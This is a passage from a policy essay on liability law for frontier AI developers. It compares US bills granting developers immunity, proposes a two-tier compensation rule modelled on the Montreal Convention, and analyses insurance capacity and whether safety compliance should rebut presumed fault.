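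Strangely, this means that families could sue under ordinary law if a developer's negligence helped someone make a pathogen that killed 60 people and injured nobody else, but the developer would be immune if the same negligence led to 150 deaths. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same threshold to trigger strict liability instead.

The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer had to state in its protocol "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could state that it would use none. Developers could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. A developer needed no new documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

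A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow certain safety requirements under the EU's AI Act, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The models would not have had to pass the agency's tests.

The bill does not state who must prove that the conditions are met. A court would probably expect the developer to prove that it published and followed its protocol, because a party claiming immunity usually has to show that it qualifies. The wording leaves unclear whether the families would have to prove recklessness or the developer would have to disprove it.

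OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a notable shift, because the company had previously focused on opposing restrictive bills. Critics called the bill unusually permissive. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the bill never left committee. The Senate extended the deadline several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, and there has been no further action.

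Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028. State authorities enforce the law, and it gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. SB 315 makes the outside check compulsory, whereas SB 3444 would have left it optional, and it doesn't offer developers immunity in return.

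### The RISE Act: protection in return for disclosure

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals use when serving clients. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Lummis argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state laws discourage investment.

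The U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* requires developers who want immunity to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card describes the training data, testing, limitations and safeguards. The specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures and appropriate uses. Recklessness or wilful misconduct removes the immunity.

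The bill covers cases like the dosing error. If the developer had met these conditions, the child could sue only the doctor or the clinic. That claim might well succeed, because a competent doctor should notice a tenfold overdose. If the error had been subtle enough to deceive a careful doctor, the child would probably receive nothing.

The RISE Act rewards disclosure rather than safety. A developer could document a serious weakness, leave it uncorrected and remain immune unless a court considered that reckless. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to check the documents. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which is a low standard if the peers publish little.

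Developers have 30 days to update their documents after discovering a new and material failure. Suppose the developer learns on 1 March that the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. If the child is hurt on 20 March, the developer keeps its immunity unless its conduct was reckless. If the child is hurt on 10 April and the developer has still not updated the documents, the developer loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the injury. If a court found that the doctor would never have read the update, the developer would still owe nothing.

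The bill would also override state law claims wherever the immunity applied. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, with no votes taken. The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, a year ago.

### New York A8833: the closest to presumed fault

New York's A8833, which Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in June 2025, is the closest of these bills to the upper tier of Article 21. It makes developers liable for injuries to people who were not using the AI system, unless they prove that the standard of care for a human performing the same function was met. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes this as strict liability, but the defense makes it closer to presumed fault.

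The bill applies when an AI system does something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it, and neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended or reasonably anticipated that conduct. Because an AI system may have no mental state to prove, the bill uses a rebuttable presumption. The court would compare the system's actions with what a human might do in similar circumstances.

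The doctor was the user of the dosing model, so the child could claim. A human pharmacist who recommended ten times the correct dose would almost certainly be negligent, so the developer would struggle to prove its defence. Its safety testing might not help much, because the comparison is with a careful pharmacist, not a careful AI company. This makes the defence harder to prove than an airline's for obvious mistakes, but perhaps easier for mistakes a good pharmacist could also have made.

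The bill has no lower tier, so the child would receive nothing if the developer proved its defence. The bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026 and has not advanced since.

### Moves towards stricter liability

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), declares the development and release of frontier AI abnormally dangerous. It has no compliance defence, and a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill covers deaths, property damage, substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

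Each frontier developer that helped create the model could owe victims the full amount, and could then recover the other developers' shares from them. Deployers and users would face no liability under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill also voids contracts that make smaller businesses reimburse the developer. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. The bill would help the child only if the same model had also hurt hundreds of other people.

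U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face federal claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, which would direct many claims to the developer.

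Several more proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have no claim under the Montreal Convention.

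Hawley's call for new AI rules at a hearing on 30 September put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But two weeks later, Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The Republican position may therefore be changing, and support for broad immunity may be weaker than when Lummis introduced the RISE Act.

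Other senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote in September that no text was public, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach. The draft would override state AI laws, which could affect California's audit clause and the bills in Ohio and New York.

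A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year and would give a liability shield to the auditors rather than the developers, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

### No guaranteed first payment

The table compares what each bill requires and what the victim could still recover if the defence succeeded.

| Bill | What must be shown | Who must prove it | What the developer still owes if the defence succeeds | Outside check |
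|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A valid certificate | The defendant | Nothing | Private certifier |
| SB 813, May 2025 | A valid certificate | The developer; the victim can then offer contrary evidence | Nothing for negligence | Private certifier |
| SB 813, as enacted | No separate defence; an audit is evidence | The victim, in an ordinary negligence claim | Not applicable | Voluntary audit |
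| Ohio HB 628 | Verification for the relevant risk | Probably the defendant; the victim must then prove misconduct and causation | Nothing | Licensed verifier |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published safety documents, and no intent or recklessness | Not stated | Nothing | Optional |
| RISE Act | Published and updated technical documents, and no recklessness | Not stated | Nothing; the client may sue the professional | None |
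| New York A8833 | The human standard of care was met | The developer | Nothing under the bill | None in the summary |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | No compliance defence | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

A developer that successfully used a defence in any of these bills would therefore pay the child nothing, whereas the child would still receive $200,000 under the two-tier rule.

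Under the Montreal Convention, airlines accept strict liability for part of each claim and keep some protection for the rest. Most of the US bills protect developers who do something for the public, such as publishing documents or submitting to checks, but give injured people nothing in exchange for the claims they lose. Neither HB 628 nor the RISE Act guarantees injured people a payment, though a legislature could add one to either bill without changing the conditions for protection.

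The bills that have not passed will lapse when the current terms of Congress and the state legislatures end around the new year. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, and may change or drop the protection for developers.

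## A two-tier rule written for frontier AI

Legislators could not simply copy Article 21 for AI, because it relies on terms such as "carrier" and "accident" that have no obvious meaning outside aviation. The eight clauses below illustrate how a statute or treaty might replace those terms. They do not come from any bill, and each involves a choice that legislators could reasonably make differently.

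1. The developer of a frontier AI model is liable when an AI incident harms someone. A company that substantially modifies a model counts as its developer. If nobody can identify the modifier, an industry fund pays the lower tier.
2. An AI incident is an unexpected harmful event, external to the victim, of which the model's output or action was a substantial cause.
3. For death, bodily injury and recognised psychiatric illness, the developer pays each victim's proven losses up to 151,880 SDR, whether or not it was careless.
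4. The developer also pays the rest, unless it proves that no negligence or other wrongful act by itself, its employees or its agents contributed to the damage.
5. Property damage, destroyed data and direct financial losses fall under clause 4 only.
6. The developer's payments under clause 3 stop at 700 million SDR per incident. The industry fund pays up to 3 billion SDR more, and can reclaim it from a developer that has no defence under clause 4.
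7. The developer must have insurance or reserved assets of at least 700 million SDR.
8. Victims may sue where they live, where the harm happened or where the developer is based.

How much weight a court should give to safety compliance under clause 4 is a separate choice, which would not change the other clauses.

### Who pays

An airline passenger knows whom to sue because the carrier's name is on her ticket. The debate about pilotless aircraft is a good test of how much it helps to know this.

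In July 2025 Kazakhstan asked ICAO's assembly to start work on liability for autonomous flight. Its ICAO working paper, *Harmonization of Aviation Liability Laws in the Era of Autonomous Flight* (2025), argues that the terms "carrier", "accident" and "operational control" may not fit flights that software directs. The operator might be a software provider or the manager of a drone network, and several companies might share responsibility. Kazakhstan suggested that ICAO first write guidance and then consider a protocol or a new treaty, perhaps with new legal roles such as "autonomous operator" and "software manager".

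The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, is much less worried. Its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) concludes that the existing strict liability rules, which direct claims to an aircraft's carrier, operator or owner, will keep working when there is no pilot on board. Stovold and Wilson think much the same of the Montreal Convention, because it regulates airlines and not the technology they use. ICAO did not add Kazakhstan's proposal to its legal work programme, and Stovold and Wilson see no sign that ICAO will take the matter up before its next ordinary assembly in 2028.

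Suppose a pilotless air taxi flies from Singapore to Johor Bahru in Malaysia, its navigation software mistakes a wet roof for the landing pad, and a passenger breaks her leg. She claims compensation from the company that sold her the flight. For a claim of that size, it doesn't matter whether the software, a sensor or the maintenance was at fault. Kazakhstan's question about shared responsibility arises only later, when the company seeks repayment from the firm that wrote the software.

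If a claim is above the threshold and the airline proves that it was careful and could not have detected the flaw, it owes no more than the threshold, and the passenger has to pursue the software firm for the rest. Channelling therefore gives the victim a defendant but doesn't settle who should finally bear the loss. The Law Commission thinks manufacturers and designers may face more lawsuits as automation increases, and it has left their liability to a general review of product liability that began in 2025.

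The deployer is the AI company that most resembles an airline, because it deals with the customer, decides what the model is for and runs the service. The developer is more like Boeing or Airbus, which Article 21 does not make liable. Clause 1 departs from aviation here because an airline employs engineers who understand its aircraft, whereas a clinic that licenses a chatbot cannot inspect the model and may have little money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that deployers can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous.

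Legislators could instead make both the developer and the deployer liable for the whole loss, as the Convention does when a passenger books with one airline and flies with another. That would protect victims better in the upper tier, where a careful developer would otherwise pay only the threshold even if the deployer was reckless. But it would expose every small business that uses a licensed model to a presumption of fault. Clause 1 keeps deployers liable under existing law, so a victim can sue a careless deployer but has to prove the carelessness.

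The nuclear-style proposal instead makes the developer the only possible defendant. This reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more cover to the industry, because they do not have to hold money against several policies for the same event. The drawback is that a deployer could ignore safety warnings without risking a lawsuit from the people it hurt.

Aviation offers little guidance on who should be liable when someone anonymously modifies an AI model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and release the altered version under a false name. Holding the original developer strictly liable for everything the altered model did might make publishing weights too risky for any company within reach of the courts. But if only the modifier were liable, victims would have no identifiable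 person to sue.

Many countries have the same problem with hit-and-run drivers, and pay the victims from a fund that motor insurers finance. Clause 1 uses that solution for the lower tier. Companies that keep their weights private would then help pay for the risks of companies that publish theirs, so the fund should probably charge the second group more. In the upper tier, the original developer would still have to prove that publishing the weights was not negligent.

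### What counts as an incident

The lower tier helps victims little unless they can easily prove the event that triggers it. The trigger in EU product liability law is a defect, which is often too hard to prove. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The criteria might include the amount of the loss, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or damage to critical infrastructure. These criteria would suit a rule that covers only disasters, since they would exclude a child poisoned by a tenfold dosing error.

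Under the 2009 treaty on ground damage, liability requires only a causal link between the aircraft and the harm. This works because a crashing aircraft never benefits the people underneath. But a model's output helps cause many events, including some in which the model worked perfectly. If a model reads a scan correctly and recommends surgery, and the surgeon's hand slips, the model's output helped cause the injury but contained no error.

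Clause 2 therefore adapts the test for an accident from *Air France v Saks*. It would sort cases roughly as follows:

| Event | AI incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model recommends ten times the correct dose and the patient dies | Yes | No ordinary patient expects this from a medical service |
| A model correctly recommends surgery, which fails | No | The model's output was normal |
| A criminal uses a model to find a way into a water plant's controls and poisons a town | Yes | The model's help was a substantial cause |
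| A criminal uses a model to correct the spelling in a ransom note | No | The help made no real difference |
| An agent shuts down a pump on its operator's valid order, and a worker is hurt | Probably not | The agent did what its operator intended |

The word "unexpected" would cause difficulty because everyone knows that AI models make mistakes, so a developer could argue that no mistake is unexpected. The statute would have to state that a general warning about errors does not make a particular error expected. It should also avoid the problem in the Altenrhein case, where a hard landing did not count as an accident because it stayed within the aircraft's operating limits. If a developer's own specification determined what was normal, the developer could exclude most incidents by writing a broad one. A better test would be what an ordinary user of that kind of service would expect.

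Including criminal misuse is the most contestable part of clause 2. AI developers would object, much as aviation insurers objected to presumed fault after terrorist attacks. But misuse is too large a part of the risk to leave out. Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks to find vulnerabilities, generate malware and avoid detection (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer with reasonable safeguards could still limit its liability under clause 4.

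A legislature that found this too harsh could copy the firm cap and the fund in the 2009 treaty on terrorism.

Victims of misuse may also struggle to show which model the criminal used. The developer's logs are often the best evidence, so courts should be able to order a search of them, and to presume the model was involved if the developer has withheld or destroyed them. The developer has no such logs when a criminal runs a published model on a private computer.

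Some harm builds up gradually. Suppose a model that advises diabetics recommends slightly too little insulin for two years, and 10,000 patients lose some of their sight, though no single answer caused any patient's loss. Clause 2 could treat all the advice given to one patient as one event. The time limit for claims should run from the day the patient learns of both the injury and the model's part in it, perhaps for three years, with a final cut-off after 30 years.

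The law also has to specify whether this counts as one incident or 10,000. Under clause 6 the developer's lower-tier payments stop at 700 million SDR per incident. If each patient has lost at least 151,880 SDR, lower-tier payments total 1.52 billion. If the injuries count as one incident, the developer pays 700 million of that and the fund pays the remaining 819 million. If they count separately, the developer pays it all. Insurers face the same question when a policy limit applies per event, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises them to consider specifying in the contract when several losses count as one. A reasonable test would be whether the injuries came from the same flaw in the same version of the model.

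### Property and money

Article 21 covers only death and bodily injury, but AI models may do at least as much harm through damaged data and financial loss, so a legislature would also have to decide how to treat those losses.

Clause 5 puts these losses in the upper tier only. If an agent deletes a business's files, the developer owes full compensation unless it can prove that it took care, in which case it owes nothing. Strict liability is easier to justify for injuries, since an injured person may need money at once and often had no way to protect herself. A business can protect itself by keeping backups, buying insurance and negotiating its contracts.

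The word "direct" in clause 5 also sets an important limit on who is compensated. If an agent disables a port's computers, the port loses fees, the shipping companies lose time, and a café near the gate loses its lunch trade. Clause 5 would compensate the port, because the agent disabled the port's own systems, but not the shipping companies or the café. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. No company could insure itself against a loss of trillions. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but any workable rule needs one.

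This leaves ordinary people in a weak position when they lose small sums, such as $1,500 that an agent sends to the wrong account. One remedy would be a small guaranteed sum for consumers' property and money, similar to the 1,519 SDR (about $2,030) that the Convention sets for baggage. Each claim would cost little, but there could be millions of them, some fraudulent.

### A sum per victim or per incident

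Clause 3 uses the current airline threshold of 151,880 SDR, which makes comparison easy. That figure comes more from old treaty negotiations than from data about losses, so a legislature should be willing to choose another and then index it. It may be too low even for aviation. Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation said Montreal's guaranteed minimum for death and injury might prove insufficient, and wanted the treaty updated for all aircraft.

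The sum could apply to each victim, as in the Montreal Convention, or to the whole event, as in the 2009 treaties. The figures of 700 million and 3 billion SDR in clause 6 come from those treaties. The table assumes that every victim dies, each death causes a loss of 1,000,000 SDR, and the developer proves it took care.

| Deaths | Total at 151,880 SDR each | In dollars | Each victim's guarantee under clauses 3 and 6 | Each victim's share of one sum of 700 million SDR |
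|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45.6 million SDR | $61 million | 151,880 SDR | 1,000,000 SDR |
| 10,000 | 1.52 billion SDR | $2.03 billion | 151,880 SDR | 70,000 SDR |
| 1,000,000 | 152 billion SDR | $203 billion | 3,700 SDR | 700 SDR |

With 300 deaths, a single sum of 700 million SDR would compensate everybody in full, and it would be more generous than a sum per victim until there were about 4,600 deaths. But the upper tier would disappear from almost every case. One patient's loss of 1,000,000 SDR would be far below 700 million, so the developer would be strictly liable for all of it and would gain nothing by proving that it had been careful. Supporters of strict liability would welcome that, but it would no longer be the airline rule.

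Setting the sum per victim also makes the number of incidents less important. A patient with an injury worth 100,000 SDR is entitled to the full amount, whether she was the only victim or one of a thousand. If the sum were set per event, the amount she is guaranteed could depend on a long argument about whether a year of bad advice was one event or many.

Clause 6 is a compromise for large disasters. The developer alone pays the guaranteed sums for the first 4,600 or so deaths, and the fund then pays until about 24,400 people have died. With one million deaths, both would run out, leaving about 148 billion SDR of the guarantee unpaid. Paying it in full would cost $203 billion, more than the estimated $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Lawfare uses as a comparison. That is also slightly more than $200 billion, the level above which, according to *Liability and Insurance for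 Catastrophic Losses*, a higher cap would probably make developers less active but no more careful.

### What insurers can cover

The insurance on sale today is far smaller than these figures. Armilla (2026), which sells AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London, raised its limit in January to $25 million per organisation, which would cover 123 deaths at the airline threshold. Its separate limit of $5 million per model would cover only 24. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, in the trade publication Insurance Business, describes limits of "$25 million or more", alongside $10 million of cyber cover.

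A large company can get more cover than one seller offers by buying policies from several insurers, and much of the present cover is in older policies that do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues call this "silent" coverage and point out that insurers have not priced the risk. Such coverage is also disappearing. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general business liability insurance.

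Trout and colleagues think that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in an optimistic forecast, but the report also describes serious obstacles. Capabilities are improving faster than reliability, so the worst accidents are getting worse. Loss records go out of date too quickly to predict much. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day. Airline insurers rarely face this, because one crash does not cause others.

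Even if the forecast proves correct, a few billion dollars would cover the lower tier for 10,000 deaths but not for a million. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Clause 7 requires 700 million SDR (about $936 million), 37 times Armilla's limit. Requiring that much commercial insurance immediately might amount to a ban on releasing frontier models, so the clause accepts reserved assets, at least until the insurance market grows. Montreal's requirement of "adequate insurance", which sets no figure, would be more flexible but easier to evade.

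There is a good argument for eventually requiring insurance, even from companies that could pay out of their own funds. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* suggests that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risk, since they build fastest. Insurance premiums would make developers start paying now for a distant and uncertain cost. Insurers may also require inspections, as they do at American nuclear plants.

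Several proposals describe who might pay above one company's limit:

- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones.
- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, favours a mutual, an insurer that the frontier AI companies would own together. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.
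- The Oxford Law Blogs post would make all frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, which would give them a reason to watch each other.

The fund in clause 6 is closest to the second and third of these. If ten developers paid equal shares over four years, each would contribute 75 million SDR, or about $100 million, a year. It is uncertain whether they would police each other, but the nuclear industry's experience is somewhat encouraging. Members of an American nuclear mutual must join an institute that inspects plants and shares best practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the utility's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored.

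A government guarantee could cover losses that exceed the fund. Tran doubts whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly produce a public good. But after a disaster that killed a million people, governments would almost certainly have to pay something, regardless of the law.

### Three hundred deaths in hospitals

Suppose a software firm in Rotterdam builds an AI agent on an American developer's model and sells it to install security updates on hospital networks. One night the agent wrongly classifies the hospitals' login servers as hacked and shuts them down in Germany, Canada, Brazil and Kenya. For three days doctors cannot open medical records or order tests, and 300 patients die as a result. Each death causes a loss of 1,000,000 SDR (about $1.34 million). The financial losses come to $5 billion, of which $4 billion falls on the hospitals,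 which must rebuild their systems and cancel operations, and $1 billion on suppliers and other businesses whose own computers worked throughout.

All four countries have adopted the eight clauses. The shutdown was plainly unexpected, so it is an AI incident, and the American developer owes the following:

| Claimants | Loss | If the developer proves its defence | If the defence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
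| 300 families | $401 million | $61 million | $401 million |
| Hospitals | $4 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
| Other businesses | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $5.4 billion | $61 million | $4.4 billion |

Each family is sure to receive about $203,000. A company that can afford to train frontier models could probably pay all 300 families this amount without insurance, and has little reason to delay.

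In the upper tier, however, winning on clause 4 would save the developer $4.34 billion, 92 per cent of which would otherwise go to the hospitals. The developer would fight much harder than if only the families' claims were at stake, and the families would have to wait for a mainly commercial dispute to be resolved. A legislature could avoid this by leaving the hospitals' losses to their contracts and insurers. Winning would then save the developer only $340 million, and it might well prefer to settle with the families.

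If clause 5 stays as it is, the order of payment matters. Suppose the defence fails and the developer goes bankrupt, leaving only the $936 million that clause 7 requires. If death and injury claims are paid first, as in the 2009 treaties, the families receive their full $401 million and the hospitals receive about 13 cents per dollar lost. If all claimants share the money in proportion to their losses, the families receive only about 21 cents per dollar.

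If the defence succeeds, the families can still sue the firm in Rotterdam for the remaining $1.13 million each, but they would have to prove that it was negligent, for instance because it let the agent shut down critical servers without human approval. The firm may have few assets, and its insurance may not cover the claims, because Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by an upstream model provider's failures until they can measure that risk. Joint liability for developers and deployers would spare the families the burden of proof but would not give the firm any more money.

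The hospitals may have been careless too, perhaps because they kept no paper records for emergencies. That would reduce their own compensation in proportion to their fault, but not the families' compensation, because the patients did nothing wrong.

The hardest problem may be proving which deaths the shutdown caused. Airlines hardly ever face this problem, because everyone knows who died in a crash. But some hospital patients die every day, and it may be impossible to tell which of them would have lived if the computers had worked. Suppose these hospitals would normally have had 1,000 deaths in three days and had 1,300. Statisticians can show that the shutdown killed about 300 people, but without further evidence, the chance that it killed any particular one of the 1,300 is only 300 in 1,300, or 23 per cent. A court that requires each family to show that the shutdown more probably than not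 caused the death would reject all 1,300 claims, and the developer would owe the families nothing in either tier.

Neither strict liability nor reversing the burden of proof on negligence helps here. One solution is to pay every family 23 per cent of its claim. Each would receive about 35,000 SDR (about $47,000) from the lower tier, and the developer's total would still be $61 million. Some families would be paid for a death the agent did not cause, while others would get much less than they deserved. That seems better than letting the developer pay nothing for 300 deaths that everyone agrees it caused.

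### Courts and countries outside the rule

Under clause 8, the family of a patient who died in Nairobi could sue there instead of hiring lawyers in California. Tran notes two other problems that clause 8 does not solve. Standards of compensation differ, and some courts function much better than others. A Kenyan court would probably award less for lost earnings than a Canadian one, and the lower tier covers only proven losses.

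A judgment in Nairobi is also useless if nobody enforces it. Kenya could impound an aircraft the next time an airline that refused to pay landed there, but an AI developer may have customers in the country and no property. A treaty would therefore have to require member states to enforce each other's judgments. Without a treaty, Kenya could require developers to deposit money before selling their services there, much as the Montreal Convention lets states demand evidence of insurance from airlines that fly into them. A country with a large market could insist on this, but developers might withdraw from a small one.

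Countries that don't join a treaty are a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. The Convention covers a flight based on where the journey begins and ends. A model has no route, and its developer cannot know in advance where its outputs will do harm. If Brazil and Kenya had not joined, and 100 of the 300 patients had died there, the guaranteed total would fall to about $41 million for the 200 families in Germany and Canada. The other 100 families would have to rely on national law. The treaty could cover them anyway, but their governments would then have less reason to join.

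If the United States stayed out, even the German and Canadian families might have trouble collecting from an American developer. Their countries could also make a local importer or representative liable, as EU product liability law does. That works for a service with a European office but does little about a model that anyone can download from abroad.

A treaty would probably take many years. Stovold and Wilson describe ICAO's usual approach as gaining experience first and reforming the law later. National statutes could come sooner. The EU or the United States might be able to impose a two-tier rule on AI developers as a condition of doing business there, much as American pressure changed the airlines' terms in 1966. But people hurt by the same accident would then have different rights depending on where they were.

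## Whether safety compliance should rebut the presumption of fault

Almost any developer trying to avoid upper-tier liability would begin by listing the safety rules it had followed. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline can defend itself by showing that it was not negligent, but not merely by showing that it followed the standard. Most of the American bills would protect developers for compliance alone.

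A developer can comply with a safety standard and still be negligent. Suppose a standard requires developers of medical models to run 5,000 test questions and publish the results. The developer of the AI model that recommends ten times the correct dose for a child has done this, but all the questions concern adults. Its engineers know that the model is unreliable about children's doses and have done nothing about it. A developer can also violate a standard without being negligent, for example if it skips a required test because it has run a harder one.

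### When compliance is good evidence of care

American courts treat following common practice as evidence of care, but not as proof. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. A court could measure a developer against the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, although it is not legally binding. An Ontario court similarly held Ukraine International Airlines to a non-binding ICAO manual.

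How much compliance proves depends mainly on whether the standard covered the danger that caused the harm. Passing a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen does not show that the developer took care to prevent dosing errors. The evidence is also stronger if the standard is recent, if outsiders wrote it, and if an inspector checked the model involved in the accident. It is much weaker if the developer knew of a danger that was unknown to the people who wrote the standard.

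### What each rule does to an extra precaution

Suppose a medical model meets every safety requirement but still has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that injures 400 patients, each with losses of $1 million. For $2 million a year, a program that checks every dose against a pharmacy database would reduce the chance to 1 per cent, but no standard requires it. The check would reduce the expected loss from $12 million to $4 million a year, so a developer that goes without it is negligent under the Hand formula.

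The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost, including the price of the check, assuming that every victim sues, the developer can pay, and courts judge care correctly. The threshold under the two-tier rules is $200,000 per victim, so the lower tier comes to $80 million per accident.

| Rule | Without the check | With the check | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $12 million | $6 million | Yes |
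| Presumed fault | $12 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Full compliance defence | $0 | $2 million | No |
| Two tiers, with a no-negligence defence | $12 million | $2.8 million | Yes |
| Two tiers, with a compliance defence in the upper tier | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | No |

Under a full compliance defence, the developer saves money by not buying a check that would remove a danger to patients, even though the check costs only a quarter of the $8 million it is worth. The lower tier helps somewhat, because the developer would then buy the check at any price below $1.6 million, but that is still far below the check's value.

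Presumed fault, however, does not reward precautions that courts overlook. Suppose the developer already uses the dose check. Releasing new versions more slowly would cost it $1 million a year but halve the remaining risk, preventing $2 million in expected losses. The developer would slow down under strict liability but probably not under presumed fault, because a court would ask how well it had tested the model, not whether it should have waited. Under the two-tier rule, slowing down would save it only $400,000, less than the cost. This is a good argument for strict liability without any threshold.

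The economist Steven Shavell (1984) explained in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* why liability and regulation each fall short. Regulators lack perfect information, so their rules don't reduce risk by the right amount. Liability falls short because some injurers are never sued and others cannot pay for all the harm they do. Using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

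In the dosing example, the regulator did not know the check was worthwhile, but the developer did. Liability gives the developer a reason to act on what it knows. A full compliance defence would remove that reason in exactly the cases where the regulator's information was incomplete.

The figures change if the developer is too poor to pay for the accident. With assets of only $80 million, it can lose no more than that however large the damages are:

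| Rule | Without the check | With the check | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | No |
| Presumed fault | $2.4 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Two tiers, with a no-negligence defence | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | No |

Presumed fault now works best, because a developer that proves it took care pays nothing. Under the other two rules, any accident bankrupts the developer whether or not it bought the check. A developer with assets below about $67 million would not buy the check under any of the three rules.

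Regulators could then require the check directly. Compulsory insurance would also work if insurers could see whether a developer used the check and set its premium accordingly. Developers that escape lawsuits, like those too poor to pay full damages, have less reason to use the check. If only one victim in five sued a rich developer under strict liability, the check would cost the developer $2 million but save it only $1.6 million.

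*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But they could not pay for the worst disasters, and many victims of bad advice will never trace their injury to a model, which favours regulation. Frontier AI therefore seems a strong case for using both.

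### What a developer could show a court today

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and normally notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the statute gives victims no right to sue. It lists the subjects that a framework must address but lets the developer decide most of what it promises, so compliance mainly proves that the developer kept its own promises.

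A developer can also weaken those promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A company can reasonably want flexibility when its technology changes every few months, but compliance with a standard that the defendant can rewrite is poor evidence of care.

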